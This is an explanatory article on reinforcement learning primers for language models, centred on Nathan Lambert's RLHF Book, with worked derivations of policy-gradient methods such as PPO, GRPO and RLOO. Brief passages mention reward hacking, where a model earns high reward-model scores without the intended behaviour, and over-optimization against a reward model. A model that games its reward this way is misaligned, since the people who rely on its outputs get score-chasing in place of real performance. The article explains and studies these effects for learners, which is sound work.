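# Reinforcement learning primers centred on language models: what they teach and what safety learners still need

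## Why did a new kind of reinforcement learning primer appear after ChatGPT?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. For decades people learned the subject from classical primers, which are textbooks and courses that use games, control problems and small worked environments. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, language-model primers have also appeared. These are books, software documentation and blog posts that present RL mainly, or only, as a way to train language models. The choice between the two kinds matters to safety learners, the people who are preparing to do or follow research on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. Many of them study alone and could lose a semester to the wrong book.

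### The vocabulary, in one small example

The central example of the new kind is the RLHF Book by Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has trained open language models at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI. The book, formally titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), introduces RL with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the action is to switch the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy gives each possible action a probability in each state. At first the policy is random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds of trial and error, the actions that led to reward become more likely, until the thermostat learns a sensible policy, such as "on below 70, off otherwise".

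Some invented numbers bring in the remaining terms. Suppose the heater raises the temperature by one degree per step, the room loses a degree per step without it, and the thermostat starts at 66°F with the sensible policy. It collects 0 at 66, 0 at 67, and then 1 at every step from 68 onwards. The return is the sum of these rewards over time. Usually a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the later ones:

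return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the return from 66°F is 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1. Without the discount, the sum would be infinite because the thermostat never stops running.

The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. Here it is 10 at 68°F, 9 at 67°F and 8.1 at 66°F. Each value equals the reward in that state plus 0.9 times the value of the next state. This relation is the Bellman equation. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) points out that modern RL methods depend heavily on it.

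Value functions are useful because rewards come late. At 66°F, the thermostat gets no immediate reward whether it heats or not, so only the value function distinguishes the two actions. The expected return is 8.1 if it heats, but only 6.56 if it leaves the heater off for one step, which lets the room drop to 65°F. Working out which of many earlier actions caused a later reward is called credit assignment, and a good part of any classical textbook deals with it.

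A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and transitions (the rules by which an action leads from one state to the next). "Markov" means that the present state and action contain everything needed to predict what follows. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, write this as p(s′, r | s, a), the probability of the next state and reward given the current state and action.

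### The same words, for a language model

A language model assigns probabilities to text, which it processes as tokens, or chunks of words. It predicts the next token from the ones before it and repeats this step to produce a completion (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, lecture slides). A language model is therefore already a policy before any RL takes place. The other RL terms need more adjustment. The right-hand column below follows Lambert's comparison of standard RL with RL from human feedback.

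| Term | Thermostat | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Room temperature | A prompt from a dataset |
| Action | Heater on or off | The whole completion |
| Policy at the start | Random | A pretrained language model |
| Transition | The room warms or cools | None: the completion does not determine the next prompt |
| Reward | 0 or 1 at every step | One score for the whole completion |
| Discounting | γ below 1 | Usually none (γ = 1) |

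With no transitions and a single reward, the problem reduces to one step in which the model receives a prompt, answers it and gets a score. RL researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine. Sutton and Barto cover bandits in their second chapter, before introducing Markov decision processes in the third. The closest match in their book is the contextual bandit, where the best action depends on a situation that changes from trial to trial.

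The bandit framing is a modelling choice. One can also treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state, and Lambert acknowledges that a multi-turn conversation makes a longer problem. But he calls the implementation for the usual single-turn case "very distinct from traditional RL". Much of the disagreement about language-model primers is about whether a beginner who has learned only the bandit version is missing something important.

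### From human feedback to checkers

The thermostat's reward can be written in one line, but nobody can do that for a good answer to a worried person who has to give a presentation tomorrow. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) avoids this problem by learning the reward from people's judgements. Lambert treats OpenAI's three-step recipe for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, as canonical.

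1. **Instruction tuning.** A freshly pretrained model only continues text. Lambert gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", and it named George W. Bush and then ran on into the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties. Training on roughly 10,000 question-and-answer examples, most of them human-written, teaches the model to answer and stop.
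2. **Reward model.** People compare two completions of the same prompt and mark the better one. A second network learns from these comparisons to give any completion a score. The InstructGPT team used 33,000 prompts here.
3. **RL.** The model writes completions for a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an RL algorithm makes high-scoring completions more likely.

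The quantity that training pushes up in the third step is, on average over prompts x and completions y,

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward model's score, π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from which training started. The second term, the KL penalty, is a charge for drifting away from that copy, and β sets its price. It is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a model that chases the score too hard can get worse by any other measure. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick trace the difficulty to the origins of the method. Its mathematics comes from control theory, where the reward is stable and a best behaviour usually exists. Human preferences drift, and a model of them has no such optimum to offer.

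For some tasks, a program can judge the model's answer. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) coined the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training on such tasks in *Tülu 3*, the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They kept the RLHF objective but replaced r(x, y) with a checker v(x, y), which returns 10 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. They chose the value 10 from pilot runs and did not tune it further. For a school maths problem, the checker extracts the final number from the completion and compares it with the known answer. For an instruction with a formal constraint, a small function tests whether the completion satisfies the constraint. Their training set had about 30,000 such prompts.

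The gains were modest. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%. Others had already trained models on answer-matching for maths, and Lambert, Morrison and colleagues describe RLVR as a simplified form of earlier methods. Their contribution was to make it one stage in the training of a general-purpose model. They also found that average scores across their tests tended to fall when they lowered the KL penalty and let the model drift further from its starting point, so over-optimization remained a danger even with a correct checker.

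### How the primers came about

Before ChatGPT, safety learners who wanted to study RL had only classical primers. Sutton and Barto wrote theirs as the main text for a one- or two-semester course. It covers bandits, Markov decision processes, dynamic programming and temporal-difference learning at length, and reaches policy gradients, the family of methods behind language-model training, in chapter 13. Universities also put recorded lecture courses online. OpenAI's *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, released on 8 November 2018, combined a short introduction, a reading list and plain code for six algorithms, including PPO, which was later used to train chat models. OpenAI built it because deep RL (RL with neural networks) had no standard textbook yet, and because people kept asking, "If I want to contribute to AI safety, how do I get started?" OpenAI advised them to study deep learning and deep RL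 because it expected both to play central roles in powerful AI, so safety methods would have to fit them. About 90 people attended the first workshop in February 2019, and nearly 300 more watched the livestream. OpenAI's review of the workshop (2019) lists building safe AI systems among its topics, along with algorithm design and robotics. The advice made sense at the time, when the leading work on learning from human feedback, by Paul Christiano and colleagues in 2017, trained agents to play Atari games. Spinning Up got its last major update in January 2020 and is now in maintenance mode.

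By then the research had begun to move to text. In 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* set out the reward model and the KL penalty in nearly their present form, and InstructGPT followed in 2022. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT that November, it said it had trained the model with RLHF, using the same methods as InstructGPT. Open-source tools for RLHF, such as Hugging Face's TRL library, were already available.

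ChatGPT did not immediately bring a rush of RL primers. Lambert recalls 2023 as a period of doubt, when many companies thought instruction tuning was enough and open research groups could not afford preference data at $100,000 to $1 million. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, adjusts the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers and needs neither a separate reward model nor an RL loop. In one of their own set-ups, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues later found that PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one and had slightly better average scores. A newcomer in those years could train a respectable chat model without learning any RL, which probably explains much of the delay.

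Lambert started his book in this interval. He bought its web domain on 20 May 2024, according to *What I've been building*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects. He started the book because he could find no online explanation for several methods in common use, as he says in the launch post *5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook (shipping now!)*. The first chapters, drafted that August, included one on rejection sampling, which filters completions with a reward model and involves no policy-gradient training. The Tülu 3 report, and with it the name RLVR, came out in November.

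In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 models. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, which the team trained by RL directly from a pretrained model, without instruction tuning. The model was rewarded for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between designated tags. The algorithm was GRPO, which is similar to PPO but has no learned value function. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The team avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had observed that they are prone to reward hacking (high scores without the behaviour the designers wanted) in long training runs. The finished R1 did use reward models for general helpfulness and harmlessness, so it combined RLVR with RLHF-style training.

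R1 gave more people a reason to learn RL. The weights were public, the paper described the method, and a student could program the reward in an afternoon. Maths problems with known answers also didn't require preference data, whose cost had kept small groups away from RLHF. Explainers on GRPO and verifiable rewards multiplied. The changelog of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reflects the same shift, with sections on policy gradients, including GRPO, added in January 2025 and a good deal more on RLVR and reasoning in June. A lecture course followed in March 2026, and Manning published the 312-page print edition in July 2026. Lambert says about a quarter of the book is devoted to RL, and he continues to correct the free web version.

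A safety learner starting in late 2026 may well wonder whether a language-model primer can replace a classical one that begins with thermostats, or only add to it. Many of the systems that worry safety researchers are language models. The bandit framing treats each response in their RL training as a single step, and GRPO drops the value function, which takes up many chapters in the older books. But Lambert writes for people who already have entry-level experience of RL, and calls his book "not a comprehensive textbook". Lambert, Gilbert and Zick warn that assumptions carried over from earlier technologies can return as blind spots in RLHF, and a reader who has never seen the earlier setting will have trouble spotting them. Models that work through long tasks, where one action changes what the next one has to deal with, also bring back the transitions that the single-turn picture left out.

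## How does the training method these primers teach work?

Language-model primers devote most of their RL pages to REINFORCE, RLOO, PPO and GRPO. All four algorithms use the policy gradient, a formula that gives the direction in which to change a model's parameters to raise the average reward. They differ mainly in the number by which they multiply each completion's contribution to that gradient.

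For example, a language model answers the same maths question eight times, and a checker marks two answers correct (reward 1) and six wrong (reward 0).

### Deriving the policy gradient

An episode, τ, is one complete run, such as a series of temperatures and switch settings for the thermostat or a prompt with its completion for a language model. Its total reward is R(τ), and its probability under the model's parameters, θ, is p_θ(τ). The derivation follows Lambert's but uses sums instead of integrals.

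J(θ) = Σ_τ p_θ(τ) · R(τ)

The objective J is the average reward: the reward of every possible episode, weighted by its probability.

∇J(θ) = Σ_τ ∇p_θ(τ) · R(τ)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, a list of slopes with one entry per parameter. Changing the parameters changes how likely an episode is but not the reward it earns, so the gradient applies only to p_θ. The sum has too many terms to compute, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3.5 × 10⁴⁰ completions of just nine tokens. Sampling does not help yet, because the terms are no longer weighted by their probabilities and so the sum is no longer an average.

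∇p_θ(τ) = p_θ(τ) · ∇log p_θ(τ)

This is the log-derivative trick. By the chain rule, ∇log p equals ∇p divided by p, and multiplying both sides by p gives the line above.

∇J(θ) = Σ_τ p_θ(τ) · R(τ) · ∇log p_θ(τ) = E[R(τ) · ∇log p_θ(τ)]

The probability is a weight again, so the gradient is an average (written E, for expectation) over episodes that the model produces. Eight completions give a rough estimate of the gradient.

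log p_θ(τ) = log d(s₀) + Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | s_t) + Σ_t log P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

An episode's probability is the product of the starting state's probability, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each transition. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum.

∇log p_θ(τ) = Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

The terms for the starting state and the transitions do not depend on the parameters θ, so their slopes are zero and only the policy's term remains.

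∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) · Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t)]

To raise the average reward, make every action in an episode more likely, in proportion to the reward that the episode earned.

Much of the method's appeal in classical RL is that the transition probabilities drop out of the gradient. A thermostat, for example, can learn this way without knowing how fast the room loses heat. This makes little difference in a single-turn language task, where the transition just appends the chosen token to the text. If the model calls a search engine halfway through an answer, the results are real transitions, but their probabilities also drop out because they don't depend on the model's parameters.

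For a language model, the sum of log π_θ over the tokens is the log-probability of the whole completion. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) builds up the same sum for supervised fine-tuning, where training raises the log-probability of an answer that somebody else wrote. The policy gradient uses this sum for the model's own answers and multiplies each sum by the answer's reward, so a reader who understands supervised fine-tuning only has to learn what the multiplier does.

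### Why a baseline does no harm

A toy policy helps to check the formula. It has one parameter θ, which sets the probability of a correct answer at p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and at the moment p is 0.25. The slope of log π is then 1 − p = 0.75 for a correct answer and −p = −0.25 for a wrong one. The true slope of the average reward is p(1 − p) = 0.1875. From the eight completions, the formula gives

(2 × 1 × 0.75 + 6 × 0 × (−0.25)) / 8 = 0.1875

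The match is exact because the share of correct answers in this batch, two in eight, happens to equal p. A batch with one correct answer would give an estimate of 0.094, and a batch with three would give 0.281. This noise is the main weakness of the plain policy gradient.

The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b from every reward. With b = 0.25, the correct answers count +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, and the estimate is

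(2 × 0.75 × 0.75 + 6 × (−0.25) × (−0.25)) / 8 = 0.1875

The result is the same, but a batch with one or three correct answers now gives 0.125 or 0.250, so the swing is a third smaller. The wrong answers, which previously had a weight of zero, now contribute too.

The baseline leaves the expected gradient alone whatever its value, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, prove line by line:

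E[b · ∇log π_θ(a | s)] = b · Σ_a π_θ(a | s) · ∇log π_θ(a | s) = b · Σ_a ∇π_θ(a | s) = b · ∇1 = 0

The middle step uses the log-derivative trick in reverse. The probabilities of all possible actions always add up to 1, so the slope of their sum is zero. In the toy policy, the average slope of log π is 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × (−0.25) = 0. The proof requires only that b not depend on the action whose reward it adjusts, but b may depend on the prompt or the text so far.

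### REINFORCE and the leave-one-out baseline

With a baseline included, this is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The name is an acronym for the update rule, "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor X Offset Reinforcement X Characteristic Eligibility". In current terms, the factor is the learning rate, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus the baseline, and the eligibility is ∇log π. The reward minus the baseline estimates the advantage, which is how much better an answer turned out than the model's usual answer to that prompt.

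The toy example used the true success rate as the baseline, but nobody knows that rate for a real model. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) estimates it from the other completions of the same prompt. For a correct answer in the example, the other seven completions include one correct answer, so the baseline is 1/7 and the advantage is 1 − 1/7 = +0.86. For a wrong answer, the other seven include two correct answers, so the advantage is 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. Because the baseline leaves out the answer's own reward, it satisfies the condition in the proof exactly.

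Subtracting the mean of all eight rewards, 0.25, would be simpler and gives advantages of +0.75 and −0.25. This breaks the condition, because each answer's reward is part of its own baseline, but the effect is trivial. Every advantage is exactly 7/8 of its RLOO value, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference.

### PPO: reusing a batch without going too far

Generating completions is slow, so it pays to take several gradient steps on each batch. Lambert gives one to four as common practice. After the first step, however, the model has changed, and the completions in the batch come from its old version, π_old. PPO corrects for the difference with a probability ratio:

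ρ = π_θ(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

If the old model gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the current one gives it 0.13, ρ is 1.3. Multiplying by ρ turns an average over the old model's samples into an average over the new model's, because π_old × (π_θ / π_old) = π_θ. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Large ratios can cause destructively large updates, so PPO maximises a guarded version:

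min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

A is the advantage. With ε = 0.2, the clip function raises any ρ below 0.8 to 0.8 and lowers any ρ above 1.2 to 1.2. The table uses the advantages calculated from the group mean, which are +0.75 for a token in a correct answer and −0.25 for a token in a wrong one.

| Advantage | Ratio ρ | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
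| +0.75 | 1.3 | 0.975 | 0.90 | 0.90 | None |
| −0.25 | 1.3 | −0.325 | −0.30 | −0.325 | Less likely |
| +0.75 | 0.7 | 0.525 | 0.60 | 0.525 | More likely |
| −0.25 | 0.7 | −0.175 | −0.20 | −0.20 | None |

In the top row, the token belongs to a correct answer and is already 30% more likely than it was under the old model. The minimum is the clipped term, which stays at 0.90 however much further ρ rises. Its slope is zero, so it gives PPO no reason to raise the token's probability further. With the same ratio and a negative advantage, the minimum is the unclipped term, so PPO still lowers the token's probability. This lets it reverse an earlier step that made a token in a wrong answer more likely. Clipping only stops a token's own term from changing its probability once that probability has moved far enough in the desired direction. Clipping also doesn't keep ρ inside the range, because all tokens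 share the same parameters and updates for other tokens can change this token's probability further.

On the first step after sampling, the two models are identical, so ρ is 1 and the clip has no effect. If training takes only one step per batch, the clip never has an effect.

PPO computes its advantages with a value function, a second network that predicts the completion's final reward at every token. In one of Lambert's diagrams, the prediction rises from 0.45 at the first token to 0.73 at the last, and the completion scores 0.73. The advantage is the final score minus the prediction, so it shrinks from 0.28 to zero along the text. RLOO instead gives every token in a completion the same advantage. PPO's token-by-token advantages require running a value network that is usually about as large as the model being trained.

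### GRPO: the group as its own yardstick

The DeepSeek team introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to get rid of that network. Besides the memory it takes up, they pointed to a difficulty in training it: the reward model usually scores only the last token, which gives the network little to learn from about the tokens before it. GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clip and takes the advantage from the group of G completions:

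A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The quantity to maximise is

(1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t [ min( ρ_{i,t} · A_i, clip(ρ_{i,t}, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i ) − β · KL ]

Here |y_i| is the length of completion i in tokens. For each token, the formula subtracts the KL penalty from PPO's guarded term. It averages the results over the tokens of each completion, and then over the group.

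In the example, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Liu and colleagues proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right", which uses the reward minus the group mean as the advantage, without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Correct answers in the group | Advantage of | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | RLOO |
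|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | a correct answer | +1.73 | +0.75 | +0.86 |
| 2 of 8 | a wrong answer | −0.58 | −0.25 | −0.29 |
| 1 of 8 | the correct answer | +2.65 | +0.875 | +1.00 |
| 1 of 8 | a wrong answer | −0.38 | −0.125 | −0.14 |
| 8 of 8 | a correct answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A learner who reproduces the GRPO column in code may get slightly different numbers. The table uses the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by the group size, 8. The GRPO code in Lambert's book uses PyTorch's default `std`, which divides by 7 and gives a standard deviation of 0.463 and advantages of +1.62 and −0.54. For groups of eight, all advantages shrink by the same 6%, so the choice makes no practical difference.

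Dropping the division matters more for the size of the steps. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is never above 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every advantage. Lambert's book, in its version of 11 September 2026, says that removing the division scales the advantage up, which is wrong for these rewards and true only when the standard deviation is above 1. With the reward of 10 that the Tülu 3 team used, the example's standard deviation would be 4.33, and the correct answers would get +7.5 without the division and +1.73 with it, the same as with a reward of 1. Anyone who switches between dividing and not dividing has to retune the learning rate.

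### Groups that teach nothing

When all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so Lambert's code adds 0.0001 to it to avoid dividing zero by zero.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls a group silent when its answers are all right or all wrong. If the model solves a question with probability p, a group of G answers is silent with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems for which others had recorded how often Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 64 attempts. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would yield no signal. With groups of 64, 17% would still yield none. For 11% of the problems, no group size would help, because the model had solved them in all 64 attempts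 or in none.

Larger groups help most with hard questions. If the model solves a question one time in twenty, all the answers in a group of eight get the same reward about 66% of the time, which leaves no training signal. With a group of 64, the size used for *DeepSeekMath*, this happens less than 4% of the time. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, discards groups with no signal and samples further questions to replace them.

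*EFRame* (2025) describes how, if a trainer adds a bonus for format or brevity to the reward, the bonus alone decides the advantages in a group whose answers are all right or all wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the effect. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, but one follows the required format and earns 0.1. The mean is 0.0125 and the standard deviation is 0.033, so the well-formatted wrong answer gets an advantage of +2.65. Without the division, it would get +0.09. The only correct answer in a group of eight would also get +2.65, even though the reward function weights correctness ten times as heavily as format.

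### Two places for the KL penalty

PPO implementations usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward, token by token:

reward − β · log(π_θ / π_ref)

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 in the reference model and now has 0.13. The logarithm of the ratio, 1.3, is 0.26, so with β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the token loses about 0.010. If the probability had instead fallen to 0.07, the logarithm would be negative and the token would gain 0.014. Over many sampled tokens, these logarithms average to the KL divergence.

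GRPO leaves the reward alone and puts the penalty directly into the loss, with a different estimate for each token:

π_ref / π_θ − log(π_ref / π_θ) − 1

This is 0.032 for the token whose probability rose to 0.13 and 0.072 for the one whose probability fell to 0.07. It is never negative, so it never adds a bonus for a shift in any single token's probability.

The placement also affects the advantages, because a penalty inside the reward becomes part of them. PPO's value network then has to predict rewards with the penalty deducted, and RLOO sums the penalty over the completion and applies the result to all its tokens. The DeepSeek team moved the penalty to the loss so that the advantages would reflect only the checker's verdicts. If all eight answers in a group are correct, their advantages are then zero, but the KL term still pulls the model back towards the reference.

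Some trainers leave the penalty out. Liu and colleagues set β to zero, arguing that a reward model is accurate only near the text it was fitted to, while a rule-based checker works just as well on unfamiliar text. This also saves the memory needed for the reference model. Lambert reports that many adaptations of RLHF code for reasoning do the same. However, the Tülu 3 team found that average scores tended to fall as they lowered the penalty. Liu's argument and this finding can both be right, since a checker that stays accurate on maths does not protect abilities it does not test.

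### Length bias and difficulty bias

GRPO divides by the length of the completion and by the standard deviation of the rewards. Liu and colleagues showed that neither division belongs in the gradient of the average reward, and that each makes training favour some answers over others.

If two wrong answers of 100 and 400 tokens each have an advantage of −0.58, dividing by length gives a penalty of 0.0058 per token for the short answer and 0.0014 for the long one. Training therefore favours longer answers among the wrong ones. Among correct answers it favours shorter ones, because an advantage of +1.73 divided by fewer tokens reinforces each token more strongly.

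GRPO's division by answer length offers another explanation for why R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout its training, which many people took as the model learning to reflect. To find out how much the formula contributed, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition maths questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead of each answer's length. Under both methods, answers lengthened as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept lengthening after the reward began to level off. With Dr. GRPO they did not, and the model's wrong answers on test questions were much shorter than with GRPO. Reasoning performance was about the same. So the loss caused part of the growth in length, while the rest came with better scores.

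R1-Zero's wrong answers averaged about 8,200 characters and its correct ones about 5,000, but this gap alone doesn't show that the loss makes wrong answers longer. As Liu and colleagues note, harder questions need longer solutions and also produce more mistakes. Other experiments do support the loss as an explanation. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that another fine-tuning method gave longer outputs when it learned from both correct and incorrect answers than when it learned only from correct ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compares training only on correct answers with training only on wrong ones, and reports the same performance trends with and without the length correction. The bias seems to affect answer length more than quality.

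Division by length affects PPO as well as GRPO. PPO's formula, as Liu and colleagues write it, does not include this division, but in March 2025 they found it in the PPO code of all five open-source projects they examined, including TRL. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length. A learner who knew only the formula would not have known that the code divided by length.

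The difficulty bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which is 0.5 when four of eight answers are correct and 0.33 when one is. This multiplies the advantages by 2 for the evenly split question and by 3 for the hard one. Very easy questions get the same extra weight as very hard ones.

Dividing by the standard deviation raises the relative weight of very easy and very hard questions, but evenly split questions still change the model most, other things being equal. Bay and Yearick worked out that one GRPO step on a question equals σ times the difference between the average gradient of its correct answers and that of its wrong ones, where σ is the group's standard deviation. Without the division, the step is σ² times that difference. For the same difference, a question with one correct answer in eight produces a step 66% as large as an evenly split question does under GRPO, and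 44% as large without the division. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes very easy and very hard prompts as getting larger advantages than evenly split ones. In the one-in-eight case, that is true of the correct answer, at +2.65, but not of the seven wrong answers, at −0.38 each.

In the limit of very large groups, Big-Math questions with success rates below 10% or above 90% would receive 24.7% of the total push with the division and 13.9% without it. In a simulated run with groups of eight, a commonly used size, the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%, so the bias at that size is real but small.

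Removing the division also has a drawback, which Lambert points out, as do Bay and Yearick. A question with a single success may be the most useful one in the batch, and Dr. GRPO gives it less weight. In the simulation, the quarter of questions that were hardest at the start reached an average success rate of 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO after 150 steps. Discarding silent groups, as DAPO does, was faster than either but took 3.5 times as much sampling. These figures come from 6,000 independent one-parameter policies like the toy above, not from a language model, so progress on one question could not help with another. Part of the gap may also come from step size, since removing the division at least halves every update unless the learning rate is raised to compensate. Whether to divide is a choice of objective. Dr. GRPO follows the gradient of average accuracy, while GRPO gives up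 some average accuracy for more progress on the easiest and hardest questions.

### How much of the machinery is necessary?

In *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) tested GRPO with different parts removed or changed. They trained three small instruction-tuned models on 1,800 school maths problems, sampling eight completions per problem and giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. One variant, RGRA, drops the ratio and the clip but keeps the group advantage and the KL penalty. Another sets all negative advantages to zero. A third drops the ratio, the clip and the group advantage and uses raw rewards. They also tested RAFT, which picks the best completion for each prompt and fine-tunes on it. The table gives the average score over five English maths tests.

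| Method | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 19.8 | 32.8 | 17.2 |
| GRPO | 25.6 | 37.3 | 20.1 |
| RGRA (no ratio or clip) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 20.2 |
| GRPO, positive advantages only | 17.0 | 35.7 | 19.8 |
| REINFORCE on raw rewards | 22.6 | 30.9 | 19.0 |
| RAFT | 8.7 | 36.0 | 19.0 |

(For Llama before RL, the paper prints an average of 13.4, but its five scores average 17.2.)

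Dropping the ratio and the clip did not hurt performance on these tests. On two Chinese maths tests, RGRA beat GRPO for both Qwen models but trailed it for Llama. The group advantage and the negative feedback did matter. The smallest model ended up worse than it began when it learned only from its better answers, and so did the 1.5B model when it trained on raw rewards. This fits the derivation. With raw rewards, a wrong answer has a weight of zero, or slightly above zero with the format bonus, so training never directly makes that answer less likely.

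RGRA's lead over GRPO is too small to be strong evidence that it is better. One of the five tests, AMC23, has only 40 questions, so a single extra correct answer raises the average by half a point. The models were tiny by current standards, and their answers could not exceed 512 tokens. GRPO and RGRA have identical gradients when a run takes only one step per batch, so the comparison is informative only for runs that reuse their batches. The comparison also doesn't show whether the KL penalty or the division by the standard deviation is needed, since RGRA keeps both.

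Lambert describes two algorithms, GSPO and CISPO, that modify the ratio rather than discard it. Both come from organisations that train very large mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network handles each token and per-token ratios tend to be unstable. GSPO replaces the per-token ratios with their geometric mean over the whole completion. It doesn't use their product because small deviations compound, so a ratio of 1.001 at each of 10,000 tokens would give about 22,000, while the geometric mean is still 1.001. CISPO changes how clipping works. Standard clipping removes the gradient for any token whose ratio has moved too far, including rare tokens at key steps in the reasoning. CISPO limits the ratio's size as a weight but lets every token keep its gradient.

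For speed, modern training systems generate text with one program and compute gradients with another. This creates a further mismatch, because the two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when the parameters are identical. Trainers correct for this with a second ratio, between the two programs' probabilities, capped at a value such as 2. According to Lambert, the major open-source frameworks, including TRL, have adopted the correction, and it matters more as reasoning traces get longer. A learner who reads current training code may therefore find two probability ratios where the PPO formula has one.

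## What does Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book teach, and for whom?

The RLHF Book covers the whole process of turning a pretrained language model into an assistant, of which RL is only one part. Manning's *about this book* describes the print edition as a "horizontal cut" through RL, theory, code, philosophy, data and product design. The 17 chapters form four parts. The page counts below come from the free PDF of 11 September 2026.

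| Part | Chapters | Pages | Main topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductions | 1–3 | 26 | What RLHF does, its history, RL background |
| Core training pipeline | 4–9 | 94 | Instruction tuning, reward models, RL, reasoning, DPO, rejection sampling |
| Data and preferences | 10–13 | 44 | Human preferences, preference data, synthetic data, tool use |
| Practical considerations | 14–17 | 39 | Over-optimization, regularization, evaluation, model character |

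Chapter 6, on RL algorithms, is by far the longest at 41 pages.

Lambert came to language models from a PhD in robotics and built an RLHF team shortly after ChatGPT came out. In the foreword to the Manning edition, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face describes the gap the book is meant to fill. A technique becomes routine at a few companies but gets only one paragraph in a paper, and a year later another team spends four months reproducing what somebody could have explained in an afternoon. The book is strongest on this kind of practical knowledge. For example, a learner would not find out from a derivation that reward models give unpredictable scores to answers cut off by a length limit. Lambert warns about this and advises trainers to score only finished answers and penalise the others.

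### The free edition, the code and the lectures

Learners don't need the print edition, because the web edition is free and gets corrections first. Lambert has released the code under the MIT licence and the chapters under a Creative Commons licence that allows non-commercial sharing. The book's site also offers all the chapters as one text file for use with a language model.

The companion code has small training scripts for several chapters. The instruction-tuning script trains a pretrained model with a billion parameters and prints its answers to the same prompts every 50 steps. The model rambles and repeats the prompt at first, but after a few hundred steps it answers briefly and stops.

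The lecture course follows the book. Two of its first four lectures are on RL, one on the mathematics and one on implementation. In *Lecture 3*, Lambert teaches the same algorithms for RLHF and RLVR and changes only the source of the reward. He also records sessions in which he answers readers' questions and corrects his slides.

### From RLHF to post-training

The changelog on Lambert's site shows that the book has expanded beyond RLHF. The chapters he drafted in 2024 covered rejection sampling, regularization, preferences and reward models, which are all parts of RLHF. In 2025 he added RL algorithms, instruction tuning, DPO, evaluation, reasoning and tool use. He reorganised the chapters in January 2026 to match the Manning edition. The abstract now describes the subject as post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, with the RLHF recipe connecting the chapters.

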